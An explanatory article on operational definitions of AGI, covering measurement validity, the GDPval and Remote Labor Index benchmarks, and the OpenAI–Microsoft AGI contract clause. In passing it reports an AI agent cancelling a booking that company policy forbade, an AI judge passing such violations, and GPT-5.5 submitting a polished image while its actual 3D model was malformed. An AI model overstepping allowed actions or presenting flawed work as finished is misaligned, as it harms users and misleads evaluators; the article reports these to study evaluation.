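# Operational definitions of AGI and whether they can settle that a level has been reached

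## What a definition must specify before anyone can check it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that is as capable as people across a wide range of mental tasks. Researchers, companies and governments often mean different things by the term. Several groups have proposed definitions meant to let people check whether a system has reached AGI or some stage on the way: the one in OpenAI's charter, which a contract with Microsoft built on; OpenAI's five-stage scale; Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI; and a 2025 test battery that gives a percentage score.

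The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about future wars by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud used it for AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could replace people in work from running a mine to planning a battle. The term spread later, through a book title. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls asking friends in "2002 or so" for a title less provocative than "Real AI". Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", and the book came out under that name in 2005. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only afterwards. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, describes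 the term as a reaction against single-purpose projects such as the chess machine Deep Blue. The term did not have to be precise to distinguish this goal from narrow AI.

Legg and Goertzel had in mind a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2024), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, including Legg, object that this doesn't specify which tasks or which people. They want definitions that others can apply, so that researchers can compare models and assess risks, and regulators have clear criteria. Mitchell adds that official AI strategies already mention AGI, and that a different definition could change how they apply.

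When a contract or law names AGI as a trigger, somebody has to decide whether AGI has been reached. *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay from AI Snake Oil, argues that a company's declaration of AGI, under any definition, gives nobody anything to act on. That may be right about the technology, but it cannot be right about such a contract or law.

### Procedures and what they measure

An operational definition states which procedure, and which result of it, decide whether a term applies. The idea goes back to the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), his laboratory reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had produced before, and every known gauge broke. He had to work out what a pressure figure could mean when no instrument could measure it. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he concluded that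 a concept is "nothing more than a set of operations". On this view, length measured with a ruler and length measured by timing a beam of light are strictly two concepts, but they can share a name as long as both procedures give the same numbers wherever both work.

Psychologists took up the idea enthusiastically. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, measured hunger as time since the last feeding. Any two assistants with a clock will agree on that number, but it overstates the hunger of a sick rat that has no appetite after a day without food. The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out that if the procedure is the whole meaning of the concept, the procedure is automatically valid, and nobody can sensibly ask whether it measures the right thing. That question makes sense only if hunger is something more than the time since the last feeding.

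Later psychologists kept operational definitions as provisional tools and used the word "construct" for what the procedures were meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the word to AI, treating a language model's capability as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, can't be measured directly. General intelligence is a construct in this sense. Several procedures now share the name AGI, and Bridgman's condition for sharing a name requires checking whether they produce the same result for the same system.

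### Seven things to fix

Suppose a company announces that its AI system translates as well as a professional. Two honest people who accept that standard and have seen every test result can still disagree about whether the system meets it, because "as well as a professional" leaves seven things unspecified.

- The tasks. The system does well on news reports and manuals and badly on poems. Ana thinks of translation as what agencies sell, which is mostly manuals. Tom thinks poems count.
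- The reference population, meaning the people who serve as the comparison. The system beats the typical person who earns a living by translating and loses to translators with a court certificate. "A professional" could be either.
- The threshold, the result at or above which a level counts as reached. Readers who compare the two versions blind prefer the system's 48 times in 100. Ana calls that as good as a human. Tom wants 50.
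- The aggregation rule, which turns many results into one verdict. Say readers prefer the system's version for 70% of news reports, 65% of manuals and 30% of poems. The average is 55%, and Ana passes it. Tom requires half in every genre, so the poems sink it. The choice matters most for a system with a jagged profile, far above human level in some areas and far below it in others.
- The test conditions. These include the time allowed, the tools, and the harness, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. With a client's glossary and three drafts the system passes, and with one bare attempt it fails. The human's conditions need fixing too: an hour, or a week?
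- What counts as one system. The company sends legal texts to one model and fiction to another, and a third checks the output. Ana judges the product. Tom judges the models, none of which passes alone.
- Who records the result. The company's graders passed the system and an outside panel failed it. Somebody needs the last word, and the phrase names nobody.

A definition is decidable when people who accept it and see the same evidence must reach the same verdict. "Translates as well as a professional" is not decidable, and it still would not be if only six of the seven points were settled.

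Something similar happened in machine translation. In 2018, Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft tested a Chinese-to-English system on news articles and announced quality "at human parity when compared to professional human translators". *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018) quotes and disputes that claim. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues then tested the same machine output under different conditions in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020).

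Whether the human translations were rated above the machine's depended on who judged them, how much text the judges saw, and the language in which the text was first written. Professional translators rated the human translations significantly higher, while language-technology researchers saw no significant difference. When professionals judged the accuracy of single sentences, they preferred the machine 49.5% of the time and the human 41.4%, a gap that chance could explain. When they judged whole articles, they preferred the human by 52% to 37%. One reason was that the machine had translated a festival's name in two different ways in consecutive sentences, an inconsistency that can't be seen in a single sentence. Half of the Chinese test texts were originally written in English, and on those the human advantage disappeared.

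The choice of human translation also mattered. Läubli and colleagues ordered a second set of translations from another agency, which edited them for fluency. Raters no longer found the machine significantly less accurate when they compared it with this set. When they compared the two human versions of whole articles for accuracy, they preferred the first by 64% to 27%, a wider gap than the one between human and machine. The system tested is long obsolete, but the problem of choosing a human baseline has grown since. In a 2026 contest in scoring translations at the Conference on Machine Translation, any reference translations will be machine output that people have edited or that software has selected and reviewed (WMT, 2026).

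### Three kinds of dispute

Two informed people may disagree about whether a system has reached a level because evidence is missing, the definition is vague, or they disagree about the concept being measured. Each cause needs a different remedy.

Evidence is missing when Ana and Tom agree on what test would settle the matter, but nobody has run it or the company has kept the results private. More testing ends that dispute. Wording is vague when all the results are in and the definition still allows two readings of them. Ana and Tom can then end the dispute only by deciding what the definition covers, for example by writing down that poems count.

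Suppose they do write everything down, run the tests, and the system passes. Tom may still say that a translator is someone who understands why an author chose a word, and that no vote among readers detects that. He accepts the data and understands the definition, but he thinks it defines something else. More data or tighter wording will not change his mind. He also doesn't have to concede because the definition is decidable, since a decidable definition settles the question only for people who accept it.

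Many disputes about AGI are like Tom's. In September 2026 the journalist George Musser described two researchers' positions in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI arrived with language models, because mastering language opened up an unlimited range of tasks. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness replies that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire Internet to learn. It is hard to think of a test score that would make them agree. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart argue that such disagreements are typical of the field, and that definitions of AGI rest on incompatible values as well as incompatible assumptions.

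When graders disagree about what they are measuring, their scores can look careless. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes three experts who rated AI responses in mental health conversations. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses. The rest was disagreement and measurement error. The disagreement was consistent, with some experts reliably scoring low where another scored high, because they held different views of what an AI should do for a person in distress. Clearer instructions might have made their scores converge, but only by making some of them grade against their own judgement.

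Vague wording does little harm until systems get close to AGI. In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared this to driving to the Bay Area. A driver leaving Chicago doesn't need a more precise destination, because the routes to San Francisco and San Jose are the same for two thousand miles. Near the coast the routes split, and the driver needs to know which city to head for. An older essay, *Disagreement on AGI suggests it’s near*, makes the same point with a holiday in New York, where the travellers eventually have to choose a theatre and then a seat.

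If a system fails every reading of a definition, people can agree on the verdict without choosing a reading. If it passes some readings and fails others, the verdict depends on which reading they choose. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *The term AGI is almost useless* (2026), points out that with smooth progress the various definitions might all have been met at about the same time, whereas jagged abilities can leave large gaps between them. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" that was useful as a direction while AI was far off but misleads people now that AI is inside it. Musser notes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others current systems still lack essential faculties.

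The New York essay goes further and treats the dispute itself as a sign that AGI is close. This inference is weaker, because people who disagree about what AGI means would argue however far away it was.

### Validity and grader agreement

Validity is how well a test result reflects what the test is meant to measure. Grader agreement is how consistently independent graders give the same system the same result. Researchers often report agreement as a kappa coefficient, κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the graders agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 when graders agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree.

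A consistent measurement can still be invalid. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran AI agents through 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations and had a language model judge each one from the transcript. The judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time when given the same conversation twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, on only 56.2% of conversations. In 11 conversations, human annotators confirmed that the agent had made a change the company's policy forbade. In one of these, the agent cancelled a booking that the policy did not allow it to cancel, and the conversation ended politely. The judge passed either 10 or all 11 of these conversations, depending on the set-up.

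Comparing databases is also flawed, because an agent that does nothing passes whenever the correct response is to change nothing. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a test of airline bookings on which do-nothing agents passed 38% of the tasks, and every grader would have reported that score.

Raising agreement between graders can lower a test's validity, because the easiest way to make graders agree is to leave them nothing to judge. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. In 81.3% of them, at least part of the score came from exact matching, which counts an answer as correct only if it is the expected string. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The two figures are probably related, since few real jobs produce a single correct string. Tests built from real jobs are harder to grade. In *GDPval* (2025), an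 OpenAI test, professionals compare pieces of work from their own occupations. Each comparison took over an hour of expert time, and the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Grading with a checklist, such as whether a legal memo cites the statute and has a summary, would raise agreement but would no longer measure whether the memo is any good. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), on labelling in educational research, warns that high agreement may reflect only habits the graders share.

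The trade-off is common but not inevitable. In the study by Läubli and colleagues, professional translators saw differences that the researchers missed and also agreed with each other more, with a kappa of 0.254 compared with 0.13. Better graders can therefore improve both detection and agreement, though they cost more. Even so, a kappa of 0.254 is low. For a definition of AGI with a threshold, low agreement matters most when a system scores near the line, because a different set of graders can reverse the verdict.

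Validity also depends on how the result will be used. A definition might closely track the loss of office jobs but be a poor guide to danger. Morris and colleagues note that some people use AGI to mark the point where extreme risks begin. A threat model describes how a misaligned AI, one pursuing aims its developers did not intend, could cause a catastrophe. A prerequisite is an ability an AI must have for a given threat model to be possible.

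## OpenAI's charter definition: outperforming humans at most economically valuable work

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". This definition compares AI with people at their jobs, so people can use it without first agreeing on what intelligence is. Morris and colleagues credit the definition for being based on what a system can do rather than how it does it, and for offering economic value as a possible measure.

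The charter doesn't include a test for AGI or say who decides whether it has been reached, even though one of OpenAI's promises depends on judging when AGI is close. If a safety-conscious rival comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but nobody can estimate that chance without knowing what counts as success.

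The 2018 charter definition at least includes something testable, but OpenAI has also used looser wording. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", which could include a system that gives brilliant advice but never finishes a job. In 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles that put less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

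### The wording, phrase by phrase

"Highly autonomous" could mean that a system finishes a job without help once given a complete brief. It could also mean that the system works out what the job is, as an employee does on hearing that a client is unhappy. *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional work, included an experiment close to the second reading, with prompts cut to 42% of their original length by leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. A system can therefore be autonomous in the first sense but not the second.

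"Outperform" might or might not include ties. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that GPT-5.2, on its highest reasoning setting, beat the human professional in 50% of GDPval comparisons and tied in another 21%. The model therefore reaches a majority, 71%, only if ties count.

Price could also count toward outperforming humans. GPT-5 produced its GDPval work 90 times faster and 474 times more cheaply than the experts. But when the researchers included the time an expert would need to check each piece and redo the ones that fell short, the process was only 1.12 times faster and 1.18 times cheaper than leaving the job to the expert.

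Whether an AI system outperforms humans at "most" economically valuable work depends on how work is measured. Suppose an economy has 100 workers who all work the same hours. Sixty work in warehouses and care homes for $40,000 a year, and forty work in offices for $90,000. An AI system that outperforms all the office workers and none of the others would fall short of AGI if work is measured in hours (40%), but qualify if it is measured in wages (60%). If work is measured by the number of tasks, the result depends on how the list divides them. For example, listing ten kinds of report separately but lifting patients only once would increase the system's share.

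In its ordinary sense, "economically valuable work" includes plumbing and nursing. Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI meant something narrower, because it closed its robotics division in 2021, but this is weak evidence. A company can close a division for many reasons, and what OpenAI did in 2021 doesn't determine the meaning of a sentence it wrote in 2018. The choice matters because a system with no body might meet the definition only if physical work is excluded.

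The phrase "economically valuable work" also needs a date, because the work people do for pay changes. When electronic calculators took over the work of people who calculated for a living, those people retrained and did something else. The phrase could mean the work people did for pay in 2018, or the work they still do for pay on the day of the test. On the second reading, each job that AI takes over may stop counting, and the system then has to outperform humans at most of what remains. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, argue that an AI able to do all current remote work, without having merely learned the test, would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs as they appear. If so, the two readings would eventually agree, but for years before that a system could meet the definition on one reading and not the other.

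Some intelligent activity has no price. Morris and colleagues give artistic creativity and emotional intelligence as examples, and add that economic measures may capture them indirectly, through books and films or the success of a chief executive. But those measures only cover what somebody sells. A father who calms his own child does what a nanny does, but nobody pays him for it. This is a good objection to the charter's wording as a definition of general intelligence, but a much weaker one to using it as a guide to when AI could take over paid jobs.

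### Being able to do the work and actually doing it

Work produces economic value only when somebody uses the result. Morris and colleagues therefore object that a definition based on economic value seems to require deployment, which law, ethics or custom can delay for reasons unrelated to ability. Cost can delay it too. In a country where only solicitors may draft wills, a system that drafts them better than any solicitor would earn nothing until the law changed, even though its ability would be the same before and after.

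"Levels of AGI" proposes that a system qualifies once it has demonstrated the required tasks at the required level, whether or not anyone employs it. The charter's wording allows this, since "outperform" refers to how well the work is done, not who is hired to do it. But somebody has to pick a set of tasks to represent "most economically valuable work", and the verdict depends on that choice. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are the two best-known attempts to assemble such a set.

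### GDPval

OpenAI's researchers took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product and, in each, looked for the five computer-based occupations with the largest total wages. An occupation counted as computer-based if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency among other things, were digital. The language model GPT-4o classified the tasks. This produced 44 occupations that together earn $3 trillion a year. OpenAI thus used wages as its main measure of importance and left out physical work.

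Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks take a person about seven hours on average. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a prospective client from a price list and international standards. The system gets the request and any files, and has to produce the finished document.

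For a subset of 220 tasks, other professionals compared the AI's work with the human expert's without knowing which was which. The blinding wasn't perfect, since xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Each model tried every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. The usual score is the share of comparisons in which the grader preferred the AI's work or called a tie. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the original results, with 47.6%.

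This kind of score counts every loss equally, however serious the error. When additional experts reviewed the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, they most often found its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 3% of the losses catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommending fraud. An employer might reasonably reject a system that occasionally makes such errors, even if it wins most of the time.

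### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues, at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, collected projects that people had already completed. They recruited 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. After filtering these samples and adding a few projects from elsewhere, they had 240, including product animations, floor plans, music and data analysis. The average project had taken 28.9 hours and cost $633, though the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

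An AI agent receives the client's brief and files. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether it passes. To pass, the work must meet the brief at least as well as the freelancer's did, and a "reasonable client" would have to accept it. An agent's automation rate is the share of projects it passes. In the first results, the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%, or six projects. Some failures were crude, such as an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes.

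Even at these low scores, the ranking depended on whether work was measured by number of projects or by dollar value. GPT-5 completed four projects worth a total of $1,180, while Grok 4 completed five worth $858. Neither came near completing "most" of the collection, which was worth $143,991.

The researchers also calculate how much a buyer would save on the whole collection by choosing the cheapest acceptable worker for each project. They call this autoflation:

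autoflation = 1 − Σ min(*h*, *a*) / Σ *h*

Here *h* is what the human charged for a project and *a* is the cost of the cheapest AI that completed it, or infinity if none did. A project that AI can do only at the human's price adds nothing to autoflation. Autoflation therefore includes cost in its measure of "outperform", unlike the automation rate and the GDPval score.

The evaluators agreed on automation 94.4% of the time, against 71% for GDPval's graders, but this doesn't show that their judgement was better. Graders will usually agree when nearly all the work fails, and even two who each passed 2% of it at random would agree about 96% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex.

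### Why one model scores 85% and 6%

Scores on both tests have risen quickly since then.

| Date | GDPval, wins or ties | Remote Labor Index, automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| February 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 4% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| By July 2026 | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
| October 2026 | – | 21.25% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

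The February figures come from Brand and Burnham, and the 84.9% from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. For October, Scale Labs lists GPT-6 Astra just behind Opus 5.5 at 20.83%, a difference of one project in 240. The launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* have no GDPval row. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, ran GDPval tasks on that model. But in the firm's version of the test, as Brand and Burnham describe it, a language model compares AI systems only with one another, so the results can't show whether any of them outperforms people.

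In official scores, GPT-5.5 matched or beat the professional in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons but in only 6.3% of Remote Labor Index projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

Much of the gap probably comes from the kind of work each test contains. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which language models do well, and the output is usually a document or spreadsheet. The Remote Labor Index leans towards work they do badly, such as animation, design and 3D models, partly because evaluators had to be able to inspect the results in a web viewer. It excludes back-end software development for that reason, although AI is good at writing code.

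Brand and Burnham also pointed to the length of the projects, which was a plausible explanation in February. On GDPval, the models won less often on longer tasks. But when the Center for AI Safety later sorted the Remote Labor Index projects by how long they had taken a person, the success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. AI took minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but failed at jobs that people do more quickly, such as transcribing music.

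Scores also depended on the harness. GPT-5 scored 0.8% on the Remote Labor Index when it worked through a graphical desktop and 1.7% through typed commands. Early runs were limited to one hour and lacked much of the relevant software. By mid-2026 each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI to criticise its drafts, so better test conditions must account for some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%. But poor conditions can't explain most of the gap with GDPval, because Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% after a first round of improvements to them.

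The graders also judge different things. On GDPval they choose the better piece of work, so a poor report can beat a worse one. On the Remote Labor Index they judge whether a client would accept the work, which can require close inspection. GPT-5.5 once submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was malformed, and an evaluator had to open it to notice. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators.

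GDPval's scores may drift upwards as the test ages. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of its tasks assume a date that has now passed. One task is to analyse the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a system that can look up what happened.

The charter doesn't specify a sample of work, so two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI has been reached. One could accept GDPval as a fair sample and say that AI already outperforms people at most of the work in it, because GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of its comparisons outright by February. The other could prefer the Remote Labor Index, on which the best agent still fails nearly four projects in five.

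Neither test alone covers enough work to settle the matter. GDPval's 44 occupations come from a list of 831, and its tasks leave out communication between people. The Remote Labor Index excludes work with clients and in teams, and Mazeika and colleagues accept that an AI could score 100% and still do worse than people at the work the index excludes. Brand and Burnham expect that even an AI with top scores on both tests would change jobs rather than automate them, with people spending more of their time planning, delegating and checking. That is a reason to doubt that a top score on either test would show that an AI is "highly autonomous" in the stronger sense.

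### Looking for AGI in the economic statistics

Someone who thinks the charter requires deployment will look at economic statistics. The obvious ones are output per hour worked and labour's share, the part of national income that goes to workers as pay and benefits.

If AI did most of a country's valuable work, one would expect output per hour to rise sharply. Labour's share of income would probably fall as machines replaced people, but it would also fall if profits rose for other reasons.

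Neither statistic can show when AI became able to do the work. The GDPval paper points out that electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, as rules, habits and procedures changed. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. An AI system could therefore pass the threshold without affecting that year's figures. Conversely, productivity might jump because businesses have finally learned to use an older, weaker system. A national average doesn't identify which system did the work, or how much help it had.

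More detailed evidence has similar problems. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026) introduces a tool that uses counts of job cuts companies attribute to AI. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or dismiss people because it expects AI to improve. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand for freelance work is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. These findings are hard to read as AI simply replacing freelancers on Upwork, the platform that supplied most of the Remote Labor Index.

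Economic statistics could confirm after the fact that AI had met the charter's definition. If businesses ran for years with few employees and produced more than before, it would be hard to argue that AI couldn't do the work. But ordinary employment and output figures in the meantime would not show that AI can't do it.

### Turning $100,000 into $1 million

In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing AI with a single economic task, turning $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Morris and colleagues like the emphasis on a complex, real-world task, but find it narrower than the charter's definition and warn that rewarding profit alone could encourage harmful behaviour. The result is easy to measure, but it could come from luck. In a fair game of chance, a gambler who stakes everything has a one in ten chance of turning $100,000 into $1 million, so one success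 among ten copies of a system would prove little. OpenAI and Microsoft's contract reportedly also used a sum of money, $100 billion in profit, as a marker of AGI.

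## The OpenAI–Microsoft contract: a profit figure, an expert panel, then fixed dates

For almost seven years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. By early 2026, OpenAI was also paying Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, and those payments would essentially stop once it reached AGI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. The companies tried several ways to make the AGI condition workable before replacing it with fixed dates.

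### 2019: a licence for "pre-AGI" technology

OpenAI began as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. Microsoft invested $1 billion and received exclusive cloud-computing rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology, according to court filings described by GeekWire. When OpenAI (2019) announced the deal, it offered to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", a term that excluded anything that counted as AGI.

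The announcement describes AGI as a system that masters more fields than any one person, each "to the world-expert level", "like a tool which combines the skills of Curie, Turing, and Bach". This is a much higher standard than the charter's, since an AI could do most paid work better than people without reaching that level. The contract used the charter's definition almost word for word. Outsiders could confirm this only in 2026, when the 36-page document became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*.

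To trigger the clause, OpenAI would therefore have needed evidence that a system met the charter's definition. Microsoft could have disputed that evidence on any point the charter leaves open, such as whether matching human performance is enough or whether physical work like plumbing counts.

The companies gave OpenAI's board the final say on whether AGI had been reached. OpenAI wrote on its website that "the board determines when we've attained AGI" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Computing's *Microsoft takes 27% stake as OpenAI becomes public benefit corporation* describes the board's authority as exclusive, while Siegler's *OpenAI Gets Their Cake and Microsoft Gets Their Stake* adds that the board was to consult Microsoft. These accounts can both be true, because having to consult Microsoft would not oblige the board to follow its advice.

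The board's membership also changed in November 2023, when the directors fired Altman and, four days later, OpenAI announced his return with a new board. Microsoft had no seat, but its executives told Altman which candidates they disliked, according to messages that GeekWire published. Because there was no agreed test for AGI, the new directors could have judged the same system differently from the old ones.

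### 2023: systems able to earn $100 billion

In December 2024, the news site The Information reported on a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. As quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), the report said OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. In documents it gave investors, OpenAI put that total at about $100 billion. According to The Decoder, this requirement supplemented the work-based definition, so a system had to meet both.

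The profit figure came from the caps on investors' returns, not from an estimate of what an AGI would earn. In 2019 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote to colleagues that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies", and she doubted that it constrained anyone much. The columnist Matt Levine joked in 2023, in a passage Willison also quotes, that OpenAI would write its investors a cheque for their capped return, say "bye" and go back to benefiting humanity. On this reading, the profit condition marked the point at which OpenAI could afford to pay off its investors.

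A threshold tied to the caps might also have risen over time. GeekWire reported from the Musk trial that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a $92 billion return on the company's $13 billion investment, with a footnote showing a 20% annual increase from 2025. Four such increases would raise $92 billion to about $191 billion. If the AGI threshold followed the same formula, a system that qualified one year could have fallen short a few years later.

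The words "ability to generate" caused a bigger problem, because they turned the dollar figure into a forecast. Suppose OpenAI builds a system and expects it to earn $20 billion a year for five years. Microsoft's analysts think a rival will match it within eighteen months and force prices down, so that it earns only $30 billion in total. The two companies have the same test results and accounts, and may agree about what the system can do, but whether it counts as AGI depends on whose market forecast is right.

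The reported wording also sets no period in which the system must earn the money. It doesn't specify whether the cost of training the next model comes off the profit, or how to divide the profit from a product that uses several models. An auditor can certify what a company earned last year but can't certify any of this in advance. OpenAI also had no profits to extrapolate from. According to The Decoder, it was losing money and didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029.

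If OpenAI's systems had already made $100 billion, that would have proved they could. Before then, OpenAI could have claimed they had the ability and Microsoft could have denied it. The quoted sentence doesn't specify who would forecast the profits. If OpenAI's board had to do it, the figure limited the board's discretion less than it seemed to, because the directors would have been judging future profits instead of present abilities.

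Some readers missed the word "ability". Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* took the clause to mean that OpenAI had to actually make $100 billion, and assumed it had to do so every year. That is a far harder test than being able to make $100 billion in total.

### Profit as evidence of intelligence

Thurrott also objected that the companies could have written a profit target into the contract without calling it AGI. Profit is a poor sign of intelligence. The iPhone, for example, has earned Apple billions of dollars without being intelligent.

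The iPhone shows that profit alone can't define AGI. The two-part version that The Decoder describes excludes the iPhone, because a phone can't do most people's jobs. But the profit condition in that version can also wrongly exclude a system. An AI that does nearly every job better than people might never earn anyone $100 billion, and so fail the test, if three competitors sold something just as good at barely more than cost. Its owner could also make it fail by giving it away.

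The best argument for the profit figure is that a contract needs a trigger both sides can check, even if it measures the wrong thing. Profit is hard to fake. A company can train a model on questions that resemble a benchmark's, but to make $100 billion it has to persuade customers to pay, and auditors can check the accounts.

Reuters compares the contract with catastrophe bonds, through which insurers pay outside investors to take on hurricane or flood risk. Early bond contracts were vague, and after a 2008 hurricane a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what the bonds covered. Later bonds moved towards triggers such as the wind speed at a named location. Wind speed is an imperfect measure of damage, since a storm can miss the gauge and still destroy a town. Insurers and investors accept that risk because they can't dispute the reading.

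The clause as reported depended on somebody's judgment that OpenAI was likely to make $100 billion in profit, rather than on an audit showing that it had.

### What each side stood to gain

OpenAI had the most to gain from an early declaration. Under the wording on its website, an AGI system fell outside Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms, so OpenAI could have kept its most valuable technology to itself or sold it to Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft gained from delay, but it may have had less to lose from a declaration than the public wording suggested. A source told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI.

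By 2025 the two companies openly disagreed. OpenAI's executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach it and his company wanted the clause removed, according to a press report summarised by OODA Loop. That February Nadella had dismissed claims to an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He preferred to measure success by whether the world economy was growing by 10% a year, which would have delayed any declaration for a long time. Each company's view of AGI suited its finances, which would have made it hard for either to accept the other's verdict, even if both views were sincere.

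OpenAI also had a strong reason not to use the clause in 2025. Declaring AGI would have started a fight with Microsoft when OpenAI needed its approval to turn its capped-profit company into a more ordinary one that could sell shares. Microsoft's early investment had given it approval rights over major decisions, and one of its executives testified that these covered the conversion. OpenAI was also in a hurry, because the Japanese investor SoftBank had the right to withhold the rest of its share of a $40 billion funding round if the conversion wasn't finished by the end of the year, as Siegler notes.

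### October 2025: a panel must agree

Microsoft approved the conversion as part of a new agreement. OpenAI (2025) announced that it would still declare AGI itself, but an independent expert panel would now have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI. Verification would still end the revenue share. Microsoft would keep access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until verification or through 2030, whichever came first.

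The trigger now consisted of two easily observed events, a declaration and the panel's agreement. Reuters points out that a payment in a biotech merger often depends on whether the US drug regulator has approved a treatment by a certain date. The buyer and seller can then settle the payment without agreeing on how good the drug is. The panel's verdict could have worked similarly for OpenAI and Microsoft.

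However, outsiders could not predict that verdict. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticized the companies for publishing no clear definition, criteria or names. The deal added someone to check the result, but the companies had not publicly fixed the tasks, the people to compare the system with, or the threshold. TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* therefore gave the deal too much credit by saying it had made AGI "a formal, technical milestone".

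The panel also had nothing to verify until OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. If OpenAI had built AGI and not declared it, the payments would have continued. Late in 2025 Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't really noticed. OpenAI kept paying Microsoft, so the remark evidently didn't count as a declaration under the contract.

Microsoft's new 27% stake in OpenAI reduced the conflict of interest. If verification saved OpenAI $10 billion in payments, Microsoft would lose that $10 billion, but its stake would gain $2.7 billion if OpenAI's value rose by the amount saved. Microsoft would therefore still prefer verification to come late.

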